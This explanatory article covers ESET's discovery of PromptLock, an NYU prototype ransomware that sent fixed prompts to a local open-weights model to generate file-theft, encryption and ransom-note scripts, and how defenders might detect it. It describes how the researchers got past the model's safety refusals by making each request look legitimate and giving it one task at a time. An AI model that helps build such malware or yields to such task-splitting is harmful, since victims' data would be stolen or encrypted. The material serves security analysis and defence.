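# Anton Cherepanov and ESET's discovery of PromptLock

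## How ESET found and announced PromptLock

In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET gave the name PromptLock to a small set of ransomware samples that used a language model to write their attack scripts while they ran. Anton Cherepanov, an ESET researcher, found the samples on a public file-scanning service and analysed them with a colleague, Peter Strýček. ESET announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had seen no attacks that used them and considered them a proof of concept, a program written to show that something can be done without using it on real targets. The samples came from a research group at New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

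### Background

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. Many operators do both. According to *Ransomware 101*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, they copy the files to a machine they control, which is called exfiltration, and then threaten to sell or leak the copies if the victim does not pay.

Security companies study ransomware by analyzing samples, which are copies of suspicious programs. One source of samples is VirusTotal, an online service that lets anyone upload a file and checks it with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services. The uploader and the participating antivirus companies can see the results. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service also keeps the files, and paying customers and antivirus partners can search them for new threats. Because anyone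 can upload a file, its presence there is no evidence that it has harmed anybody. The uploader could be a victim, a criminal checking whether the scanners catch a new program, or the program's author with no malicious purpose.

The PromptLock samples also depended on ordinary software. An open-weights model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss:20b on 5 August 2025. It has 21 billion parameters and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), so a well-equipped home computer can run it. Ollama, one of OpenAI's launch partners, is software that runs such models on a user's own hardware and passes requests to them from other programs. Go, which ESET calls Golang, is a programming language that lets a developer build versions of one program for several operating systems. Lua's *Getting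 started* describes Lua as a lightweight scripting language designed to be embedded in other applications.

The PromptLock samples were Go programs that sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss:20b through Ollama and ran the Lua scripts that came back. OpenAI had published the model twenty days before the samples reached VirusTotal, so this version of the code was almost certainly less than three weeks old when Cherepanov saw it.

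### The two researchers

Cherepanov is a senior malware researcher at ESET, whose page for his work, *Anton Cherepanov*, lists 36 articles. A conference biography on InfoconDB, also titled *Anton Cherepanov*, describes his job as hunting for and analysing "the most complex threats". It lists his interests as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and automating malware analysis.

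His 2017 white paper for ESET on Industroyer, malware for attacking electricity grids, is a good example of that work. Cherepanov is its only named author, though he also wrote a blog post with Robert Lipovsky, another ESET researcher, that came out the same day, 12 June 2017, according to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware. In *WIN32/INDUSTROYER*, Cherepanov (2017) showed that the program could send commands in four of the protocols that industrial control equipment accepts, and so open and close switches and circuit breakers in substations directly. One component was set to launch the attack on two dates, 17 and 20 December 2016. Part of Kyiv lost power that month.

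Cherepanov wrote that the malware "could have been" the attackers' tool in the December blackout, but that this was unconfirmed and the investigation was still going on. ESET went slightly further in its press release on Industroyer, calling the malware "likely involved". Eight years later, ESET's press release on PromptLock was also bolder than its technical account. Cherepanov sometimes used strong language himself, though. In the Industroyer release, he called the malware the most dangerous threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet, the program used to attack Iran's nuclear programme.

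He later worked on NotPetya, a massive ransomware outbreak. In October 2018 he and Lipovsky published what ESET billed as the first evidence linking NotPetya to Industroyer. They reported that the group behind NotPetya was using a backdoor, a hidden means of access, whose code strongly resembled Industroyer's. This record is a good reason to trust Cherepanov on what a piece of code does and whether it resembles anything earlier, but less so on who wrote an anonymous file with no known victims, and why. To determine that, he would have needed evidence from outside the file, and he had very little in August 2025.

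Strýček has a shorter published record. ESET's page on him, *Peter Strýček*, lists his title as malware researcher and includes six articles. The earliest, from March 2023, is about fake WhatsApp and Telegram apps that stole cryptocurrency. In November 2024 he and Martin Smolár analysed Bootkitty, which they presented as the first bootkit of its kind for Linux. A bootkit is malware that loads before the operating system.

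The two men were already working as a pair before PromptLock. On 18 July 2025 they noticed a malicious file with odd paths inside an archive for WinRAR, a file-compression program, and worked out that attackers were exploiting a flaw nobody had reported. They contacted WinRAR's developer on 24 July, and the developer released a full fix on 30 July. ESET published the findings on 11 August in *Russian RomCom group exploits new vulnerability, targets companies in Europe and Canada* (2025). PromptLock came two weeks later. They have continued to publish together, most recently in October 2026 on a backdoor used to prepare a destructive attack on a Ukrainian grain company.

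### The find

In an interview ESET published after the discovery, Cherepanov said that VirusTotal is one of the company's key sources of malicious samples. He said part of his daily work is to review malware newly uploaded there for anything novel or undetected.

Nobody can read every upload, so hunters write detection rules. A rule lists features that a suspicious file might contain, such as particular strings of text, and the hunter gets an alert when a new upload matches. Hunters usually write these rules in YARA, which VirusTotal describes in its guide for new users as essentially a programming language for rules that recognise malware. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that Cherepanov's own rules flagged the PromptLock file, and that he and Strýček then inspected it for some hours.

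A match only flags a file, so the two researchers still had to establish what the program did. By the time ESET announced the discovery later that day, they had extracted the hard-coded prompts and found references to gpt-oss:20b. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) reports that neither Cherepanov nor ESET had ever seen anything like it. In the ESET interview, Cherepanov said he felt "thrilled but cautious" about the discovery.

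Published accounts disagree by a day about when Cherepanov found PromptLock. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that someone in the United States had uploaded the files to VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. Bloomberg Law dates Cherepanov's discovery to the morning of 26 August, but CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, which cites Cherepanov, dates it to 25 August. The reporter may have confused the upload date with the discovery date, or the time difference may explain the discrepancy, since an evening in New York is already the next morning in Bratislava, where ESET has its headquarters. Bloomberg Law's account is more specific and fits the other known dates, so 26 August seems more likely.

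Whichever date is correct, ESET announced PromptLock within a day or so of finding it, on 26 August. It had taken twenty-four days to publish the WinRAR flaw, but publishing that before a fix existed would have put users at risk, and PromptLock had no vendor to wait for. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that he knew nothing of the code's origins except that it was uploaded from somewhere in the United States. ESET therefore told the public what it judged the samples to be before anyone there knew who had written them.

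### Three announcements in two days

ESET announced the find in a thread on X and a blog post on 26 August, and in a press release on 27 August. In all three, ESET claimed that PromptLock was the first of its kind and judged that it was probably a proof of concept, but the space given to each point varied.

ESET wrote in the thread that several indicators suggested PromptLock was a proof of concept or a work in progress rather than finished malware deployed "in the wild", meaning against real victims. ESET said it was publishing anyway because it saw it as "our responsibility to inform the cybersecurity community about such developments".

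Cherepanov told Bloomberg Law that sharing finds in general lets companies and other organisations update their defences. That reason applies only weakly to PromptLock, which nobody was known to have used. A better reason for announcing it is that if one person could build ransomware around a freely available model, others could too, and defenders would benefit from knowing this early. ESET's phrase "such developments" suggests that it had this in mind. This argument holds whoever wrote the samples, but it supports a warning about the technique more than an alarm about this particular malware.

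The short blog post carries both researchers' names. ESET (2025) began it by announcing the discovery of "the first known AI-powered ransomware". In the next paragraph, ESET said that PromptLock had not turned up in actual attacks and that it thought the malware was a proof of concept or a work in progress. The company later added that the discovery mattered "regardless of the intent behind PromptLock", which left open the possibility that its author was not a criminal.

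In its press release a day later, ESET (2025) shifted the emphasis. It led with "a new type of ransomware" that uses generative AI to carry out attacks, and called it a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. In the headline, ESET wrote "the first AI-powered ransomware" without the word "known", which made it a claim about what existed rather than what ESET had come across. ESET first used the words "proof of concept" in the last of five summary points and repeated them in the fourth paragraph of the text, both times with the assurance that the threat was "very real". ESET did not mention in the release that it had seen no attacks.

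ESET's blog post and press release differ slightly on PromptLock's function for destroying data. In the blog post, ESET wrote that the function appeared not to have been implemented yet. In the press release, it described the function as "already embedded in the code", though inactive for now. Someone who read only the press release would therefore think the program was finished, whereas the blog post suggests it was not.

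Cherepanov's remarks in the release are more guarded than the text around them. He claimed that a well-configured model was now enough to create complex, self-adapting malware, but he qualified the danger to defenders, saying such threats could make detection much harder "if properly implemented". He used the same condition when he spoke to CyberScoop.

ESET also published fingerprints of the files, which other defenders could use to look for them. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint and any change to a file alters it, so a company can check its machines for a known sample without a copy. The thread on X listed six fingerprints. The blog post now lists seven, four for Linux and three for Windows, all under ESET's detection name Filecoder.PromptLock.A. ESET has edited the post at least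 once, on 3 September, to add a note about the university's study, but the note does not mention an extra file, so it is unclear when ESET added the seventh.

News coverage did not always make this caveat clear. CyberScoop's report began with ESET's claim to have identified the first AI-powered ransomware "in the wild". Several paragraphs later, it quoted ESET's statement in the thread that the evidence suggested the malware was not in the wild.

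## What the samples did and what "AI-powered" meant

### From prompt to script

According to ESET, PromptLock requested Lua scripts from gpt-oss:20b to list the files on the machine, inspect the likely targets, exfiltrate some of them, and encrypt files. The scripts could run on Windows, Linux and macOS, though ESET reported builds of the Go program only for Windows and Linux.

The scripts encrypted data with a 128-bit version of SPECK, a lightweight cipher from the US National Security Agency, according to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*. PromptLock contained a prompt requesting the encryption code, whereas conventional ransomware contains the code itself, so the model had to write the cipher on each run.

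CyberScoop, which saw screenshots from ESET, reported that besides writing code, the model was prompted to check files for personal information and draft a ransom note. According to The Hacker News, the prompts called for a note tailored to the affected files and the type of machine, such as a personal computer, a company server or a power distribution controller.

ESET wrote in its press release that the AI "autonomously decides which files to search, copy, or encrypt". This is a fair description of how the files were chosen, but whoever wrote the prompts had already set the model's tasks.

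Cherepanov and Strýček knew all this from the prompts and the model's name, which they could read in the program. These are strong evidence of what the program would request but weaker evidence of what would happen next, because the harmful scripts were not in the file and the model would generate them differently each time. Cherepanov allowed for this in the interview ESET published, saying only that "in the most likely scenario" the malware would exfiltrate files and then encrypt them.

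Splunk, a company that sells software for searching computer logs, later tested a sample. Its *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes running the sample on a Windows 11 virtual machine and redirecting its requests to Splunk's own copy of the model. The model's replies were slow and some requests timed out, which Splunk's researchers attributed to the limited power of their test machine. They then extracted the prompts and submitted them by hand. The resulting encryption script worked after "minor tweaks".

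Splunk confirmed ESET's reading of the prompts and found that the model's answers were close to usable. It did not show that the sample could carry out an attack by itself, because the researchers had stepped in where the program stalled. Better evidence comes from the New York University team that created the program. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's prototype could complete the whole attack sequence unaided in the laboratory, though individual steps sometimes failed.

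The design also helps explain why ESET described the destruction function as not yet implemented in one place and as embedded but inactive in another. Much of a function in a program like this is a prompt, so an analyst could reasonably use either description if the prompt is in the file but the program never sends it. Splunk found a prompt for securely deleting files and got a script by submitting it manually, which is consistent with both descriptions.

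Shrinivas Dongaonkar, a researcher at the security company SonicWall, examined a sample about a year after ESET's announcement. He writes in *AI Meets Ransomware* that the malware uploads the files the model rates as valuable and then securely erases them. He does not say whether he watched this happen or worked it out from the prompts. Raz and colleagues report that destruction worked in their tests, so some version of the program had a functioning destroy routine. ESET may have had a different build or read an unusual design too cautiously, but the published analyses do not settle which.

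### "AI-powered" and "AI-written"

PromptLock called a language model while it was running. A criminal can also use a model to write ransomware that then runs without one, but "AI-powered" describes something unusual about the samples only if it means that the program itself called a model.

In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that a cybercriminal had used its Claude models to develop, refine and distribute several ransomware variants, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Banning the account would not stop copies already in circulation, because they contained their own attack code. PromptLock, by contrast, would have very little left to run if it lost contact with its model. The 2026 paper *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* makes a similar distinction between attackers who use models to be more productive and malware that calls a model at run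 time. It describes the PromptLock prototype as carrying prompts instead of pre-written attack code.

ESET did not keep to this distinction. The web address of its interview with Cherepanov contains the words "AI-written". The interviewer asked how he had reconstructed the prompts "used to write the malware", and how he could be so certain that gpt-oss:20b had created it. Cherepanov replied that the code contained references to the model. Those references show which model the program called, but they are not evidence of who or what wrote it. Its author may well have used a model to help write the Go code too, but ESET published no evidence either way.

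PromptLock only partly supports Cherepanov's claim in the ESET press release that AI was "eliminating the need for teams of skilled developers". Somebody still had to write the Go program and the prompts, although they could leave much of the attack code to the model. The Hacker News likewise called PromptLock another sign that AI was helping criminals without technical expertise to develop malware, but the Claude case it discussed next was much better evidence for that.

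Some of the less specialised coverage was clearer. PC Gamer's *Oh goody, the 'first known AI-powered ransomware' has been discovered* explained that "AI-powered" was the key term, and that PromptLock was not just ransomware whose code a hacker had generated beforehand.

### Why "prompt injection" is the wrong term

CyberScoop described PromptLock as essentially "a hard-coded prompt injection attack", and the phrase spread. Notebookcheck's *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs* used nearly the same words. *PromptLock* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), cites CyberScoop's article as its source and similarly attributes "prompt injection techniques" to the malware.

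In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. This works because language models do not reliably separate the data they are processing from the instructions they should follow. PromptLock did not need prompt injection because its prompts were the operator's instructions, given openly to the model.

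CyberScoop may have meant jailbreaking, which is phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training. Even that is doubtful, because Raz and colleagues say they used no specific jailbreaking techniques. They worded each request to look legitimate and gave the model only one task at a time. This could be called mild jailbreaking, since the wording concealed the purpose, but it is not prompt injection.

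The mistake matters because the two problems need different defences. A company guards against prompt injection by limiting what its own AI systems read and what they can do, which would not stop an attacker who brings a separate model. Later in the same article, CyberScoop used the term correctly when it reported researchers' concerns that attackers could turn companies' AI agents against their owners. ThaiCERT then presented a warning about such agents as ESET's main lesson from PromptLock, but CyberScoop had attributed the concern to AI security researchers in general, and ESET's own announcements of the find were about ransomware.

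### Where the model was running

PromptLock's design did not require its model, gpt-oss:20b, to run on the victim's computer, though it could if the machine was powerful enough and already had the model. Many readers thought the model ran there because ESET said that PromptLock used it "locally".

ESET soon clarified to The Hacker News that PromptLock does not download the model. An attacker could instead set up a proxy or tunnel to relay a connection from the victim's network to a server running Ollama and the model. The press release used the more careful phrase "locally accessible".

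The independent analyses support this. Splunk found that the model took up about 13 gigabytes of disk space and judged that it would not be feasible for a program to download it first. The sample Splunk examined contacted a fixed network address to reach the model. Dongaonkar pointed out that one machine on a network could host the model for all the others, which would then need little computing power. The model also ran on a separate machine in the NYU experiments. The word "local" therefore meant that the model did not run on OpenAI's servers, but gave very little indication of where it did run.

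Several journalists drew conclusions of varying quality from the term "AI-powered". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* argued that OpenAI could not report the attackers because the requests never reached it. This is right, and it gives attackers an advantage. Companies that run models as a paid service can spot abuse and close accounts, but OpenAI cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss:20b.

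Notebookcheck went further and wrote that there was "no external API traffic to track", meaning no requests to an outside model. That is true only if the model is already inside the victim's network. The article's next paragraph reported that an attacker could use a tunnel to an outside server, which would produce such traffic. PC Gamer made a similar mistake, saying that the ransomware used no online resources and that people could defeat it by not running AI on their own machines. A victim who had never installed a model would still be at risk if the program could reach the attacker's model.

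Sending the stolen files to the attacker also creates network traffic, wherever the model runs. Splunk's sample had two more fixed addresses for this.

Raz and colleagues also recorded network activity during a run on a simulated company server. Traffic rose and fell with the requests to the model and stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. A defender looking for unusually heavy traffic would probably miss this, but would have a better chance by looking for connections to unfamiliar servers or for programs that have no obvious reason to contact a language model.

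### Two runs of the same file

ESET warned that PromptLock's indicators of compromise "may vary between executions". An indicator of compromise is a trace that helps defenders recognise an attack, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address. Cherepanov said that security products could still flag the malware because part of it never changed.

Suppose somebody runs the same Windows sample on a home laptop that holds tax returns and family photographs, and on an office machine that holds payroll records. The model writes different scripts on each computer, and picks out the tax returns on the laptop and the payroll records on the office machine. If the ransom notes work as intended, they differ too. The Go program is byte for byte the same on both, including its prompts, the name of the model and the addresses it contacts.

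The scripts vary partly because the files differ and partly because a language model normally chooses each piece of text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different code on the same computer. Raz and colleagues found no two identical pieces of generated code in their experiments, even when they repeated the same prompts in the same environment. CyberScoop's second article, *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, called the prompts polymorphic, a term for code that changes form from one copy to the next, but it was the scripts that changed.

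A defender who recovered a script from the laptop could therefore do little with its fingerprint on the office machine. There might not even be a script to recover, since Dongaonkar found that the malware ran its scripts directly in memory. But the Go program's fingerprint would match on both machines. Cherepanov made this point in *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*, telling The Stack that "robust security solutions could flag these executables as malicious". If Raz and colleagues meant the executable itself when they wrote that the program's "binary footprint" is different every time, they were wrong.

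Cherepanov's answer works well for a file that somebody has already identified, but it is less reassuring for the first victims of a new one. Md Raz, the NYU paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that no major antivirus vendor detected the file when his team uploaded it to VirusTotal. The executable was as constant then as it was after ESET's announcement, but the antivirus engines could not yet recognise it.

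Any new malware has some of this advantage. PromptLock probably had more than most, because an engine searching the file for familiar attack code would have found English sentences in place of much of it. Still, Raz's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a VirusTotal scan mainly tests whether engines recognise a file, and a full security product can also respond when a running program starts behaving badly. The fixed prompts also gave defenders distinctive text that a detection rule could match. Cherepanov's rules picked out the file within about a day of its upload.

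An attacker could also give the program a new fingerprint by rebuilding it with small changes. ESET's list already had seven fingerprints under one detection name. Cherepanov's answer is convincing for the samples that ESET found, but ESET's warning applies more strongly to an attacker who kept changing the executable as well as relying on varied scripts. Defenders would then need to look at what the program does.

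Splunk put together six detections, including one for uploads to remote servers and one for a hundred or more file deletions. But Raz and colleagues found that their prototype did not produce the bursts of disk activity typical of ransomware, because it targeted only a few valuable files. In the run they examined most closely, it encrypted nine files. A rule that requires a hundred deletions could easily miss an attack on that scale.

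Dongaonkar recommended watching for communication with the model, including connections to Ollama inside or outside the victim's network. This seems the most promising approach, since an attacker can vary the scripts and rebuild the executable, but the program still has to reach a model. It will be harder where staff use such models for ordinary work. Splunk's researchers noted that many companies do not know which models their employees have installed, and such a company would struggle to tell PromptLock's requests from its employees'.

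## Why ESET called it a proof of concept, and what New York University disclosed

### What ESET could tell from the samples

ESET's descriptions of PromptLock concerned three separate issues: the author's purpose ("proof of concept"), how complete the program was ("work in progress"), and whether anyone had used it, whatever the author intended ("in the wild"). A work in progress could still belong to a criminal who plans to finish it. An analyst who has only the file can usually judge how complete the program is, but needs reports from victims or their computers to learn whether anyone has used it. The code may contain no evidence of the author's purpose.

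In its thread on X, ESET cited "multiple indicators" that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and CyberScoop's August report contains two. Cherepanov said that ESET's telemetry, the data its products send back from customers' computers, had shown no attackers using the malware. ESET also noted that the function for destroying data appeared unfinished.

ESET had seen no attacks using PromptLock, but this was not strong evidence that it was a proof of concept. The code was so new that an attacker would have had little time to use it, and ESET could see only its own customers' machines. The apparent lack of a destruction function was not strong evidence either, because the function may not have been missing. If ESET misread that part of the program, it reached the right conclusion partly from a wrong premise.

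A better clue is that one prompt in the samples included a Bitcoin address for the ransom, apparently the known address of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator. Any ransom would have gone to Nakamoto, so a criminal could not have profited from this version. ESET called the address notable in its press release but did not give it as a reason for calling PromptLock a proof of concept. Daily Security Review's *PromptLock Ransomware Uses AI to Encrypt and Steal Data* did treat it as a sign of a prototype, along with the unfinished destruction function and the SPECK cipher, which it called weak. The cipher is the least persuasive of these signs, because being designed for small devices does not make SPECK easy to break.

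A researcher might have used the Bitcoin address as a harmless placeholder, but so might a criminal who had not yet set up a way to collect payments. The upload from the United States showed only where the uploader appeared to be. ESET could not tell from any of this evidence who had made the samples or why.

In the interview ESET published, Cherepanov said the malware had some sophistication and novelty but that the current implementation "does not pose a serious threat". He was already playing it down in comments to The Stack in the week of the announcement, before ESET had publicly mentioned a university.

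### How the NYU team came forward

A group at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, led by Professor Ramesh Karri, wrote the samples. The US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and a New York State agency funded the work. According to Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, the team began in late July and finished its evaluation by the end of August. It therefore started before OpenAI released the model that the samples used.

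Md Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it there without knowing where it came from. He said the discovery and the press coverage had led the team to move up its plans to announce the project. The paper appeared in the last week of August, within days of ESET's announcement.

Accounts differ on when the team contacted ESET. NYU Tandon says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, which would be 28 August. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* puts the contact in the following week, after the paper had come out. In its note about the study, dated 3 September, ESET did not say when the team had contacted it.

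These dates may be compatible. The university could be counting from the paper's publication, or ESET may have taken several days to check the claim before updating its post. Daily Security Review reported that a researcher claimed the malware as their own shortly after ESET's disclosure and said the project had leaked. That supports an early date, but Raz said the team uploaded the file itself, which doesn't fit well with a leak.

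In its note, ESET wrote that the team's prototype "closely resembles" the samples from VirusTotal, which is a weaker claim than saying they were the same program. CyberScoop went further and reported that ESET had updated its posts to note that NYU researchers created the malware. ESET did not say in the note whether it had compared its files with the team's copy.

There is little reason to doubt the team, though. The prototype and the samples were both written in Go and used the same model, scripting language and cipher. The team ran its experiments on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, which closely match the machines mentioned in the samples' prompts, according to The Hacker News. Nobody else is known to have claimed the files.

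ESET added that the study "supports our belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept", and it stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Its description of its earlier belief is fair but slightly simplified, since ESET had said in both the thread and the original blog post that PromptLock might be a work in progress.

### The experiment

Raz and colleagues tested their prototype with two of OpenAI's open-weights models, gpt-oss:20b and the larger gpt-oss:120b. They used a Windows virtual machine to represent a personal computer, a Linux virtual machine to represent a company server, and a small, cheap computer called a Raspberry Pi to represent an industrial controller. They ran the prototype ten times with each model in each environment. For each run, they put 200 to 500 files on the machine, ten of them sensitive.

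The program first had the model list the files and choose targets. It then tried to read their contents, picked an action, carried it out and wrote a ransom note. If a script failed, the program could tell the model what had gone wrong and ask it to try again. Many of the success rates therefore allow for retries.

Both models found nearly all the files on each machine, but the smaller model recognised only 63% of the sensitive files as sensitive, and the larger one 69%.

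| Simulated machine | Sensitive files identified, 20b | Sensitive files identified, 120b | Runs in which 20b read the files | Runs in which 120b read the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 63% | 69% | 28 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The results for the personal computer probably overstate how well the models would do on real files. The models chose targets from a list of file names, and the planted files had names that mentioned tax returns, passwords and social security numbers. People's real files often have less helpful names. On the controller, the important files were ones such as configuration data, which matter to the machine's operation but do not look private. Both models missed more than half of them. The percentages count only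 how many of the ten planted files a model found, so flagging harmless files did not lower its score.

Some news coverage overstated how well the models identified sensitive files. Washington Square News and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* both reported that the models identified 63% to 96% of them, but the actual range was 38% to 83%, depending on the model and the machine. The 63% is the smaller model's average for identifying files. The 96% appears to come from a different measure, the share of already chosen files on which the larger model's attack worked.

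The larger model often refused to open private files. The paper reproduces one refusal, made on the grounds that the request would help somebody steal private data. The attack continued, and the program encrypted the files it had already chosen without reading them, but the ransom note could not draw on their contents. The paper nevertheless gives both models a perfect score for ransom notes and describes the notes as consistently personalised, which is hard to reconcile with the larger model's failure to read the files in 23 of 30 runs.

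The paper's scoring of target selection has a similar problem. Raz and colleagues write that success at this stage required finding all ten sensitive files, but they credit the larger model with success in every run on the controller, where it found only 48% of them. They must have used a looser standard, so the file-by-file percentages are a better guide to what the prototype could do.

### When encryption counted as a success

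With one exception, both models chose to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and destroy them on the controller, so the encryption results come from the server runs. The smaller model's script encrypted files in 8 of 10 runs, but only 1 of those 8 scripts followed the specification for SPECK, the requested cipher. The other 7 contained small errors. The larger model encrypted files in 9 of 10 runs and got the cipher right each time.

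The paper's second author, Meet Udeshi, has put the prototype's success rate at "high-80% to 90%". That is about right if success means the final attack script ran and affected its targets. Across both models, encryption worked in 85% of runs and destruction in 95%. The smaller model's attacks affected 90% of the files it had chosen, while the larger model's attacks affected 96% of its chosen files.

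The summary overstates the results for other parts of the attack. The paper reports that files were successfully stolen in 65% of runs, but its separate results for the two models, 70% and 50%, average 60%. If success means encrypting files with the correct cipher, the two models together succeeded in 10 of 20 runs. The rates for the last step also don't account for the sensitive files that the models missed earlier. If the smaller model's attacks worked equally well on sensitive and other files, they reached about 57% of the planted files (90% of 63%).

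Even faulty encryption would lock victims out of their files. But a criminal who wants to be paid needs to be able to restore the files, and would have to adapt the decryption program to the mistakes in each victim's script. Raz and colleagues say this is possible for most of the errors, but that in rare cases the encryption could be weak or the files unrecoverable. They concluded that the task needs a model like the larger one. The samples that ESET found specified the smaller one, which is another reason to think the samples were not ready for criminal use.

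### What the prototype left out

The prototype started on a machine where the attacker could already run programs. It had no means of breaking in, which is often a large part of the work in a real attack. It could not spread to other computers on the network or gain greater privileges on the machine it was on. It did not try to survive a restart, and it had no advanced methods of hiding from security software. Raz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that adding some of these abilities would bring the program closer to real ransomware.

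The New York University researchers estimate that a complete run uses about 23,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and would cost roughly $0.70 at commercial rates for GPT-5. They add that open-weights models could reduce that cost to zero. The estimate covers only model fees. An attacker would still have to pay for hardware to run an open-weights model and, more importantly, find a way into the victim's network.

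### Whether ESET mistook it for criminal malware

After the team came forward, iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as "functional ransomware developed by malicious actors". Washington Square News reported that ESET initially believed hackers had developed the system, and Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* says ESET thought it had found the ransomware in the wild. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says security analysts mistook the program for real malware.

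Most of this misdescribes what ESET announced. ESET's first thread included the proof-of-concept caveat, as iTnews itself reported in August. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) described the disclosure more accurately, as confirmation that PromptLock was "indeed only" a proof of concept.

The critics have a better case when they object that ESET seemed to attribute the samples to criminals. ESET never named a criminal group or said outright that the author was a criminal. But in its press release it presented PromptLock as a development in cybercrime and said that "early variants have already surfaced". Readers could easily have concluded that criminals were developing it, and ESET did little in the release to prevent that impression. It would have been more accurate to say that the author might be a researcher.

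Raz said the alarm rested on an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was ransomware in the wild. He did not say whose belief he meant, but the description fits some of the headlines better than it fits ESET's thread. He also argued that the episode shows such systems are sophisticated enough to deceive security experts into thinking they come from real attack groups. This does not follow. ESET's experts doubted that the program was finished or in use, and they could not have ruled out a criminal author however sophisticated it was, because the code did not show who had written it.

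The confusion also helped the team. Raz told CyberScoop that the program was widely covered because people had presented it as being in the wild, and he called the upload "a stroke of luck".

### Whether the team should have uploaded it

A more serious criticism of the team is that it uploaded the file to VirusTotal without clearly marking it as academic work, as iTnews reported. The paper says that the team never deployed what it generated outside controlled test environments and that "no usable ransomware samples were released". But files on VirusTotal are available to the service's customers and partners, and security companies other than ESET have since examined samples.

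The NYU team released a sample of the program, but in the announcement that Slashdot quotes, the university called the prototype "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment".

That is true of the file as it stood, as far as the public evidence shows. An unskilled criminal who simply ran it elsewhere would probably have got no answer from a model, and so no attack code. But Splunk's researchers got a nearly working encryption script by giving the file's prompts to their own model, so a skilled criminal could have made some use of the sample.

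The upload probably added little danger, because the paper describes the design in detail and prints prompts. Raz said the team had held back many other materials, including scripts and records of its requests to the model, for fear that attackers would use them. This caution was sensible, but it makes the unlabelled upload look more like an oversight than part of a plan for what to release.

The team could have avoided most of the trouble by putting its name and a contact address in the program. Cherepanov could then have asked the university about it before ESET announced anything. He could not have trusted the label alone, since a criminal could write one too.

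## Whether it was the first, and whether the threat was real

### "First known"

ESET claimed to have found the "first known AI-powered ransomware." PromptLock was clearly ransomware, and it clearly used a language model to do some of its work while it ran. Whether it was the first known case is harder to settle, because two other programs came close.

One of them is LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in a notice on 17 July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. That was almost six weeks before ESET's announcement. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) reports that attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies while posing as ministry officials. CERT-UA linked the emails, with medium confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

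LameHug queried a language model for commands, ran them, and sent the attackers documents and information about the computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen APT28 using it against Ukraine in June. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls this the group's first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, goes further and calls it the first known malware to use a model in this way.

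LameHug was therefore AI-powered in the same sense as PromptLock, and attackers had used it on real targets. But nobody has reported that it demanded money, so it was spyware, not ransomware. LameHug doesn't disprove ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first, but only because the claim is limited to ransomware.

ESET later overlooked that limit. In a threat report released on 16 December 2025, ESET (2025) wrote that AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock. LameHug would have been a much better example, since PromptLock was a laboratory prototype.

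The other program, MalTerminal, is a more serious problem for ESET's claim. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented it at a conference in September 2025. Its researchers reasoned that malware that calls a commercial model must contain a key for the service, so they searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for such keys. They found more than 7,000 files containing keys, almost all harmless. The rest included a set of Python scripts and a Windows program that prompted its operator to choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine, and then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code.

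SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025) dates MalTerminal from a web address in the program. OpenAI had deprecated that address in early November 2023, so the researchers concluded that the program was probably written before then. This is good evidence but not proof, because programmers sometimes copy outdated addresses from old examples. Still, PromptLock could be older only if MalTerminal's author had used an address that was deprecated almost two years earlier.

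The researchers found no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal or tried to sell it. They thought it could be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security testing. ESET faced much the same uncertainty with PromptLock.

| Program | Ransomware? | Probably written | Publicly reported | Known use against real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | If the operator chose it | Before November 2023 | September 2025 | None |
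| LameHug | No | By June 2025 | July 2025 | Ukrainian government bodies |
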